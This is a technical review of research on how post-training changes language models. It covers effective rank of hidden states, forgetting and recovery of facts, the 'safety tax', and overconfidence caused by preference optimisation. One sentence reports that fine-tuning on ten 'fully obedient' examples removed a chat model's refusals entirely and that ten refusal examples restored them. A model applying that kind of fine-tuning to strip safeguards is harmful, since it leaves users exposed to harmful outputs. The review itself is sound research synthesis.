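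Cosine similarity can miss the loss of a direction because the largest singular values dominate it. If the singular values 100, 1, 1, 1 become 100, 1, 1, 0, one direction has disappeared but the similarity is still 0.99995. Qi and colleagues therefore also measured the largest change in any singular value, relative to the top one. This change averaged at most 0.04 per cent in the stages that followed SFT, but reached 8.6 per cent in the heaviest SFT run. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, changed by between −2.4 and +3.2 per cent. Training Llama 3 8B on human preferences with PPO changed its stable rank from 154.5 to 154.4.

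So post-training rarely makes weight matrices collapse. But the effective rank of the hidden states can still fall, because it also depends on how a matrix lines up with its inputs. Suppose the inputs vary along two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, and a matrix stretches these directions by factors of 1 and 3. The output variances are 9 × 1² = 9 and 1 × 3² = 9, so the effective rank is 2. If training keeps the same singular values but turns the matrix so that it stretches the wide direction by 3 and the narrow one by 1, the output variances become 81 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.07.

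Real training turns the weights far less than this, but much of its effect comes from turning them. Qi and colleagues split each change in the weights into three parts. "Reshaping" alters how strongly a matrix stretches its existing directions, "rotation" connects inputs to outputs in new combinations, and "routing" uses input or output directions that the original matrix did not. When they added only rotation and routing back to the base model, it scored higher than the fully trained model or at most 4.3 points lower in 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved mathematics scores by at least one point. The exception was a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It scored 20.3 points lower without reshaping.

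This result makes it unlikely that post-training works by weakening whole directions in the weights. It cannot show whether hidden states occupy fewer dimensions, because the study did not examine activations or normalisation layers. Small rotations in many layers could also add up.

Some papers also apply the term "effective rank" to the change in the weights. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning to predict an agent's environment produced weight changes of higher effective rank than other training did. But a weight change of either high or low rank could reduce the number of dimensions the hidden states use or leave it the same.

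### A collapse that effective rank would miss

Preference training can ruin a model's outputs through a shift that effective rank does not detect. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four driving decisions by how serious their consequences would be. The loss scores each reply by its average log-probability per token and, unlike DPO, has no reference model. After 504 training steps, the model ranked the best decision first in 99.5 per cent of new lists. But when it wrote text, almost every sample ended up repeating "textt", a token that the base model had ranked far down its vocabulary.

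The researchers traced this to nearly the same vector being added to the final hidden state at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected replies. Because this offset changes the scores of all the replies by similar amounts, it barely affects a loss that compares replies, but it does affect the output layer, which eventually scores one token above all others. When the researchers added only the average offset to the base model's hidden states, that token scored highest at nearly every position they tested. Random vectors of the same length did not cause the collapse. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this loss.

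The offset also appeared under ordinary DPO, where it did not damage the model's writing. This fits the prediction that DPO mostly shifts the mean hidden state, and it independently lends some support to Raina and colleagues' finding of nearly parallel shifts.

A shared shift leaves effective rank unchanged, as in the worked case with one-token replies. But the hidden states also moved in ways that varied from token to token, which could have raised or lowered the rank, and the researchers did not measure rank in the collapsed models.

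Without centring, the same offset would look like dimensional collapse. For example, in a four-dimensional cloud whose eigenvalues all equal 1, an offset of length 3 changes the uncentred eigenvalues to 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the apparent effective rank falls from 4 to 2.2. Liu and colleagues subtract the mean explicitly, while Li and colleagues assume in their formula that the hidden states are already centred.

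### How much changes from one run to the next

A difference between two checkpoints is hard to interpret without knowing how much it would vary across repeated training runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each hidden state by a few active features from a large dictionary. For 500 texts, they recorded which features at layer 14 were active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest of these links. They defined the distance between two models as the share of all links found in either model that appeared in only one of them.

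SFT moved the links by 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, clearly more than the 0.034 to 0.038 between runs that differed only in random seed. After the same number of steps, DPO moved them by 0.032 to 0.036, compared with 0.030 to 0.033 between its own runs. Only one of the four DPO runs was further from the base model than any two runs were from each other. GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use for RLVR, produced no detectable change beyond the variation between seeds. Recomputing the links on a different type of graphics processor also moved them by about as much as a new seed did.

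These figures describe links between features, so they don't show how much effective rank varies between runs. The training was also light, and it taught the model to call software functions, not to be polite or refuse requests. But the experiment shows why a single run is weak evidence for a small change. Chen and colleagues prove that when this test treats the base model as one more run, k runs cannot give a p-value below 1/(k+1), however large the effect. With three seeds, the number that Liu and colleagues mention, the p-value could not be lower than 1/4. The case for a drop in rank would then have to depend on the size of the drop and on replication by others.

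Chen and colleagues also found that apparent signs of narrowing after reinforcement learning can come from the base model. The links were heavily concentrated on a few features both before and after GRPO. In the base model, the top 1 per cent of active features received 42.7 per cent of the total link weight, and the level after GRPO was about the same.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also found that SFT changes a model's features more than reinforcement learning does. SFT removed many features and introduced many new ones, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the original set. Replacing features need not reduce their number or the dimensions they span, so this result is not evidence that rank rises or falls.

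Reinforcement learning can still narrow the representations of particular concepts. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 school mathematics problems and tracked the angular spread of hidden states for 18 concepts, such as units of time. They defined a concept's spread as the largest cosine distance between any example and the concept's average direction. For most concepts, the spread barely changed at most layers. The clearest exception was "minute", whose spread at layer 27 fell from 0.711 to 0.594. Because a single outlier can determine the largest distance, this fall may involve few examples. It is compatible with the fall in rank that Li and colleagues found during RLVR, but is much more local.

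### Why the two main results disagree

The choice of text may explain much of the conflict. *Less is More* (2025) measured local intrinsic dimension in RoBERTa, an early transformer language model, before and after fine-tuning on different datasets. The dimension fell only on text from the dataset used for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran their model on equal numbers of texts from six categories, four of which matched the training stages: general instructions, mathematics, code and refusals. Li and colleagues used ordinary web text for their pretraining measurements. If they did the same for Tülu, they may have missed a narrowing that affects only chat replies or refusals. The fall that Liu and colleagues found may not extend to ordinary text.

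The choice of tokens could have a similar effect. SFT makes replies more alike in format and tone, which could bring their hidden states closer together when researchers pool every token of a reply. The last token of an unrelated text might not show this convergence. Liu and colleagues say that safety training concentrated hidden states late in the reply. This is evidence for a local effect, but the earlier analysis of refusal training predicted it at the start of the reply.

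The developers of Tülu also trained their model differently, using a broad mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model, while Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in successive narrow stages. Broad training could increase the variety of hidden states, and narrow training could reduce it. Researchers could find out which of these differences matters by measuring both models on both sets of texts, at the same layers and tokens.

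The conflict is less direct for DPO. Liu and colleagues say that preference training makes hidden states point in more similar directions, whereas Li and colleagues found a rise in effective rank. Both could happen in the same model if the similarity comes from a shared offset and the remaining variation becomes more even. But centring should remove that offset, and Liu and colleagues don't report similarity separately before and after centring for the DPO stage.

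Effective rank can therefore rise or fall after post-training, and neither study shows that training for behaviour lowers it more than other training does. The evidence for a local narrowing is somewhat better because it comes from different models and measures. Still, none of these studies shows a general loss of dimensions when judged by raw eigenvalues and matched controls.

| Study | Object measured | Layer | Tokens | Training | Change |
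|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank of hidden states | Last | Last token of each text | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Up, up, down |
| Liu and colleagues | Effective rank of hidden states, as a share of dimensions | Not specified for the table | Pooled from prompts and fixed replies | Four stages of SFT, ending with safety | Down at every stage |
| Qi and colleagues | Singular values and stable rank of weights | All | None | SFT, DPO, PPO, RLVR and others | Almost none |
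| Li, Javanmardi and colleagues | Average shift of hidden states | Last | Preferred and rejected replies | Per-token ranking, SimPO (a related method without a reference model), DPO | Shared shift, which covariance does not register |
| Chen and colleagues | Links between sparse features | 14 and 22 | Last token of each text | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Beyond run-to-run noise for SFT, borderline for DPO, not detected for GRPO |
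| Tang and colleagues | Angular spread of 18 concepts | Five layers | Tokens that express each concept | GRPO | Mostly none, with a few contractions |
| *Less is More* | Local intrinsic dimension | Last | Tokens from held-out text | Predicting masked words | Down only on the dataset used for training |

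## Does a loss of dimensions erase facts?

If fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions a model uses, the model would lose only the facts stored solely in the dimensions that faded. Researchers have tracked rank and knowledge together mainly during pretraining, so the best evidence on whether they rise and fall together comes from there. Studies of fine-tuned models test more directly whether a fact is gone when the model stops giving it.

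### Strong directions and faint ones

Li and colleagues deleted directions from the hidden states of six pretrained models, then tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. They ranked the directions by variance and removed either the top 10 or all but the top 10, then did the same with the top 50. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
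|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Guessing would score about 0.25. Every model scores worse than that when it keeps just ten directions, and only slightly better with 50. Yet removing the top ten barely lowers the scores.

The drop to chance is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because the cut is far more severe than any change researchers have measured in post-training. Even in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model used about 890 dimensions at the end. The deletion also happened after training, when the output layer had already learned to use all the directions. A model that lost dimensions gradually could move information into the ones that remained. SciQ also isn't a pure test of memory,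 since evaluators often show the model a passage that contains the answer.

The other half of the result is that these models barely need their few strongest directions for SciQ. This is a problem for using effective rank to measure knowledge, because a few strong directions can change effective rank a lot. For example, in a cloud with 2,048 dimensions whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the top ten directions hold 36 per cent of the variance. Deleting them raises effective rank from about 280 to about 770, although the cloud now has ten fewer directions.

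Li and colleagues also followed Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters through pretraining. Effective rank dropped at the very start, grew for a long stretch, then fell again. While it grew, the models' probabilities came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose suddenly once this matching had levelled off, and most of the gain came while effective rank was falling.

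This is compatible with the deletion experiment, because effective rank can fall without erasing the weaker directions. In a simplified linear model that Li and colleagues analysed, training separates common tokens first and rare ones later. The rare tokens reuse existing directions, and the larger singular value then grows faster than the smaller one, so effective rank falls even though both are growing. Real models may differ, since Li and colleagues describe the weaker directions in those models as contracting. But a contracted direction can still carry information, unlike a deleted one. The timing shows that a model can gain many facts while its effective rank falls. It doesn't show that the fall helps the model learn them, because the models were also training on more text throughout.

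### Rank across many models

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares separate models instead of stages of one training run. The researchers trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, varying the amount of text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. They then measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which holds one weight vector for each token.

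Higher rank usually went with lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and almost the same loss, the rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum. Training settings explain much of this variation. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, but the loss fell only up to a certain batch size and then rose. Stronger weight decay also preserved rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay.

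Pythia-14M gets worse late in pretraining, just as the rank of its output matrix drops sharply, and earlier researchers blamed the drop. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither its rank nor its performance collapsed. A version trained on less text with smaller batches ended up with a much lower rank, but its loss didn't get worse, so low rank alone was not enough to cause the damage.

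They also tested forgetting by fine-tuning the models on Python code and then measuring their loss on the original kind of text. The fine-tuned models ended up with similar losses whatever rank they had started with, and those with the most collapsed output matrices tended to have the lowest losses.

Low rank did become a problem when the researchers quantized the models, or stored their weights at lower precision. Some of the smallest models had performed well despite an extremely low rank, but quantization damaged them severely. This suggests that a model can use information in faint directions, but that small errors obscure it more easily.

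The study is only indirect evidence about facts in chat models because its models were tiny, its main measurements were of a weight matrix, and loss on general text might barely change if a few rare facts disappeared. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the rank of the last-layer hidden states, which varied less than the rank of the output matrix and did not explain the differences in performance.

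### Why discarding information can help

The information a model loses may have been useless. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes training as lossy compression, like saving music as an MP3, which leaves out sounds people can't hear. The paper estimates two quantities from a model's hidden states. "Complexity" is how much information the states contain about the text the model has just read, and "expressivity" is how much they contain about the text that follows. Dividing expressivity by complexity gives a score for how well the model compresses. A score of one means everything the states retain about the input helps to predict what comes next.

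In OLMo 2 7B, expressivity rose early in pretraining and complexity fell later. Across 47 open models, the compression score correlated at 0.52 with average results on six benchmarks. Complexity correlated at −0.38, so models that retained less information about individual input tokens tended to do better. Expressivity alone did not predict benchmark results.

Conklin and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Complexity hardly changed, but the hidden states of Llama models separated preferred replies from rejected ones more clearly after post-training. Among Gemma models, only the latest generation showed a consistent increase in this separation. The researchers conclude that most compression happens during pretraining and that post-training edits what remains.

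That is some evidence against a general compression of representations during post-training, but the method is too coarse to determine what happens to facts. It compares the direction of each hidden state with 100 random reference directions, and it mostly measures information about single tokens and short phrases. It also doesn't count dimensions. Post-training could erase a fact, such as who founded a particular company, without visibly changing these numbers.

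### Where a tuned model keeps its facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for individual facts inside models before and after post-training. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the developers' instruction-tuned versions, and versions trained with SFT only. The facts were simple statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish words. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in its subject, for example "The city of Paris is in France" with "The city of Seattle is in France".

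To find where a model uses such a fact, they adapted causal tracing, which runs the model three times and copies hidden states from one run into another.

1. The model reads the true statement after four worked examples, and the researchers record its hidden state at every layer and token.
2. The model reads the false statement in the same way.
3. The model reads the false statement again, but this time the researchers replace one hidden state with its counterpart from the true statement. They then compute ln [P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)] for the model's verdict.

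If a replacement pushes the verdict towards TRUE, that layer and token carry information about the fact. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of where the information is. Du and colleagues averaged these maps over many pairs of statements and compared the averages between models.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and instruction-tuned models had correlations between 0.980 and 0.998 on seven datasets. The SFT version matched the base model about as closely. The correlation was among the highest on the dataset of facts taken from the fine-tuning data, where post-training was most likely to have an effect.

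The correlations make the agreement look slightly stronger than it is, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and the maps automatically agree wherever both are zero. On statements of the form "x is smaller than y", the maps differed by as much as 0.5 at one position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the tuned model's own hidden states clearly carried these facts at nearly the same places as before tuning.

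Du and colleagues then copied hidden states between models. States from the base model almost always shifted the tuned model's verdict as expected, but states from the tuned model often failed to do the same in the base model. The researchers infer that the tuned model can still use the old representations but has also developed new ones that the base model can't use. If fine-tuning had merely deleted some of the old representations, the rest should still have worked in the base model. The failures suggest that some facts have moved or changed form.

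However, simple true-or-false statements are an easy test. That Paris is in France appears many times in nearly every model's training data, and the statement contains the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. An obscure date that the model has to produce unaided might be lost long before these facts are. The study shows that post-training doesn't reorganise how models store common facts, but it doesn't show what happens to rare ones.

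### Measured losses

The worry that alignment makes models less capable is older than the collapse hypothesis. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of an "alignment tax" to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. A later study by Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), merging models was the best remedy Lin and colleagues found. These results showed that benchmark scores can fall after alignment, but developers have changed their training methods a lot since then, and a lower score doesn't show what the model has lost.

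In a more recent and detailed study, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 post-trained models with their starting points, question by question, on 12 benchmarks. This comparison can reveal losses that an average hides. If a model stops naming one president correctly but starts naming another correctly, its average score stays the same.

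The researchers counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from guessing. The expected share of all answers is (1−a)(1−b)/(k−1), where a is the accuracy before training, b is the accuracy afterwards and k is the number of options. With four options and 60 per cent accuracy both times, this is about 5 per cent.

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with peaks in questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. These results are the best evidence here that behaviour-targeted training makes a model lose some facts, or at least some correct answers. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish a lost fact from one the model still holds but no longer produces. Some failures were clearly about format. Models trained on code answered inside Python programs,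 and one group of models gave a number instead of the letter of an option. The researchers also sampled replies with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would have switched some answers.

They found no reliable benefit from merging models. But they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier studies had often merged eight or more.

Losses can be much larger when safety training follows reasoning training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. The examples came from either DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, and the percentage of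 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME24 (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly halved average accuracy, from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent. Training on a thousand refusals is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge of mathematics and science. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to think briefly about everything, because every training example had the same short thought. This could also explain why it scored below the model from before reasoning training, which could still work through a problem in the ordinary way. SafeChain, whose examples had long reasoning, reduced accuracy much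 less.

But the experiment can't confirm this explanation, because Huang and colleagues did not try to restore the lost ability and had no control model trained on harmless questions with equally short thoughts. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost accuracy. The smallest loss was one point on GPQA, after a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was trained on SafeChain. A model of the same family generated SafeChain's examples, so they probably resembled what the distilled model would have written anyway.

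Later research has tried to eliminate the tax. One method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning, and others use safety examples that contain reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and trains on them with verifiable rewards. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. This definition includes any drop, whether the model has lost an ability or has just stopped using it.

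### Hidden or erased?

One way to test whether the facts were erased is to retrain the model briefly on examples that don't contain them. If the model can then recall the facts again, it must have kept them.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented people so that they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

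To see whether the facts had survived, they fine-tuned copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The first half could retrain the model to answer such questions but couldn't supply the facts needed for the second half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent in copies made after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96 per cent in copies made at the end of that training. Most of the forgetting was therefore "spurious", meaning that the model had kept the facts but no longer used them to answer the questions.

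The same can happen to behaviour. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of a fully obedient agent, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from refusing every harmful request in a standard test to refusing none. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99 per cent.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can hide thousands of facts at once without erasing them. They use a small network in which each fact has a key (its subject) and a value (its answer). The keys have the form

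k = √α μ + √(1−α) e,

where μ is a vector common to all facts, e is specific to one fact and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network computes a hidden state h = W₁k, rescales it to a fixed length and reads the answer from the result. Forgetting then happens as follows.

1. Training on new facts changes W₁, which also moves the hidden state of every old fact. How far an old state moves depends on the overlap between its key and the new keys, and this overlap is close to α for nearly every pair.
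2. The old states therefore all move together, according to dh/dt = −αδ, where δ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states.
3. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their errors agree and the shift is large. It favours that part of the vocabulary over the old answers.
4. Rescaling makes this worse. If the shift grows to three times the length of the part specific to a fact, and is perpendicular to it, that part makes up only 1/√10, or 32 per cent, of the rescaled vector's length.

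The differences between the old facts are still there, but the shift masks them. It also masks the differences between the new facts, so once the network has to tell those apart, training partly reverses the shift and many old facts return, even though they never reappear in the training data. Over a longer period, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause lasting loss.

Hiding the facts would hardly change the effective rank, as with the shared shifts in preference training. The rescaling shrinks the cloud of representations by about the same factor in every direction except the direction of the shift, so the facts can disappear from the replies without any loss of dimensions.

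The researchers tested the account in larger networks. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shared part of the change in the output scores removed the sudden collapse and left only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked real facts that it could already recall. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly eroded when the new facts were random attributes of invented people. It never recovered when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, because the type of product is a clue to the manufacturer, so the shift kept helping and training never reversed it.

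Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest singular direction from the change in each weight matrix, which restored recall of most of them. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones.

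This is strong evidence that a large drop in recall can be mostly a failure to retrieve facts the model still stores. But it comes from teaching new facts to one small pretrained model. Refusal training is similar in that many prompts lead to the same few words, and the shift it causes might persist because it stays useful. However, nobody in this line of work has yet tested whether removing one direction from a safety update brings back facts that a chat model no longer gives. The slow erosion also means that some forgetting is real, and more training should cause more of it.

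### What predicts forgetting

If lost dimensions caused forgetting, some measure of change inside the model should predict how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found a better predictor in the model's outputs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, then measured its losses on six other benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and common sense. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting than SFT.

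The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the trained model's replies on the new task. For original probabilities p and new probabilities q, it is Σ p ln(p/q). Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the original model gives each of them half the time. The divergence is 0.02 if training changes the split to 60–40, and 0.51 if training changes it to 90–10. Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original than it needed to.

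Reinforcement learning tends to find the smaller change because it takes replies the model produces and makes the good ones more likely, while SFT pulls the model towards whatever examples someone has chosen. To test whether the size of the change matters more than the algorithm, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task in which they could calculate the correct solution closest to the original model. SFT on that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

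The divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting on the image task and 71 per cent in the language models. On the image task, changes in the weights explained at most 58 per cent, and changes in hidden activations at most 55 per cent. The rank of the weight updates could not explain any of the variation, because every method produced full-rank updates. The researchers did not test the effective rank of hidden states, so the comparison doesn't rule it out as a predictor.

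In Tülu, effective rank rose during SFT and fell during RLVR. If falling rank caused forgetting, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than SFT, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused less. They studied different models and tasks, so this is only suggestive evidence against the hypothesis.

Preference training doesn't automatically bring the benefits of reinforcement learning, which in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments came from training the model on replies it produced during training. They also tried SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares right and wrong answers from a fixed dataset, and it behaved much like SFT. A simple method that trained the model only on its own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning.

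Later work suggests that distance from the original model doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two training runs whose replies had drifted equally far from the original by another measure. One retained 83 per cent of its earlier performance and the other 95 per cent. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier skills than SFT did, despite a larger KL divergence. After reinforcement learning, the model still used 68 per cent of the attention heads that the original had used for chemistry questions, compared with 52 per cent after SFT. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues had measured it on the new one, so the results don't directly conflict. Their reinforcement learning also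 started from the SFT model, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two methods.

The choice of training examples may matter more than the algorithm. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model and a small Qwen model on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma, which comes from another developer, forgot much more than the small Qwen model. On one demanding science test, the small Qwen model did better after SFT than the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the problem to individual tokens. Some training examples contain a token to which the model gives a low probability while giving another token a high one. When the researchers left these tokens out of the loss but still trained on the rest of each example, forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks.

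## Why are preference-tuned models overconfident?

Much of the knowledge a model seems to have forgotten is still in it, and the same may be true of information about uncertainty. A model can become overconfident even when its hidden states still separate doubtful cases from clear ones, because training can make its output probabilities too sensitive to the difference. The collapse hypothesis instead attributes overconfidence to training removing the dimensions that separate these cases, which would leave the model no basis for being less confident in the doubtful ones.

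OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early example of calibration getting worse after post-training. On part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability the model gave to each option with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.7 per cent before post-training to 7.4 per cent afterwards. Yet the two versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in a range of exams, and the post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

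### Newer models

The problem has persisted. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, testing the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
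|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7, while accuracy rose in every model. The increase in ECE ranged from about 2 points in the larger Llama to 32 in the smaller Gemma. "Tuning" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

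Researchers disagree about which training stage causes overconfidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration, especially when it lasted longer or used synthetic data, and that RLHF then did little further harm. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on Qwen3-4B using identical data, and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave good calibration while reinforcement learning and DPO made it worse. The results are compatible because the later study used SFT to teach correct answers to test questions, whereas ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate whole replies.

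The pattern also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning may improve calibration by some measures outside multiple choice. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) initially found no consistent trade-off between alignment and calibration, but under stricter conditions it found that alignment harmed calibration every time.

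Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied preference training more directly. They deliberately chose four notably badly calibrated models trained with RLHF or DPO: Vicuna-7B and versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered general, medical and elementary science questions with a single letter, and its confidence was that letter's share of the total probability of the four options. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.22 to 20.10 per cent. They report that the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

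Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model trained on pairs of replies favours the preferred kind more heavily than people did. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter even when that letter is wrong.

### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

We would expect the standard training objective to cause this exaggeration. Suppose a model is equally likely to give reply A or reply B, and 60 per cent of people prefer A. RLHF then works as follows.

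1. The reward model learns a score r for each reply, such that the share of people who prefer A is p = σ(r(A) − r(B)). This means r(A) − r(B) = ln[p/(1−p)], which is ln 1.5 if p is 0.6.
2. The language model learns to maximise its average reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The best solution makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).
3. Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives

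π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × [p/(1−p)]^(1/β).

With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the odds in favour of reply A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives reply A about 98 per cent of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this and show that DPO has the same optimum. They say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. The table gives the resulting probability of the favoured reply when both replies start out equally likely.

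| People who prefer the reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same arithmetic applies to right and wrong answers, although people's preferences are not probabilities of being right. A model might be unable to tell apart a group of questions where A is correct in 60 per cent of cases and B in the rest. The cross-entropy loss for SFT on the correct answers is lowest when the model's probability for A matches that frequency of 60 per cent. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers would push the probability to 98 per cent at β = 0.1. This may be why *Know When You're Wrong* found good calibration after SFT and worse calibration after DPO on the same data. It used β = 0.05 for DPO, at which the optimum in this example would be 99.97 per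 cent.

This derivation does not require the model to lose a dimension. The preference for A over B remains, with its log-odds multiplied by ten, so dividing them by ten restores the 60 per cent exactly.

This repair is exact only because the model started at even odds. Suppose instead that the reference model gives A odds of 4 to 1 and people are evenly split. Training then leaves the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, and dividing the log-odds by ten would wrongly reduce this to 53 per cent. A real model mixes inherited knowledge with exaggerated preferences, so one divisor should help but not repair everything. Training also stops short of the optimum, and may get closer on some questions than on others.

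Slocum and colleagues tested the account by changing the training objective. One part of the KL penalty keeps replies probable under the reference model, and the other, an entropy term, rewards variety. They gave the entropy term its own weight, α, and left the first part with weight β. In theory, raising α above β has the same effect as training with DPO and then flattening the probabilities of whole replies.

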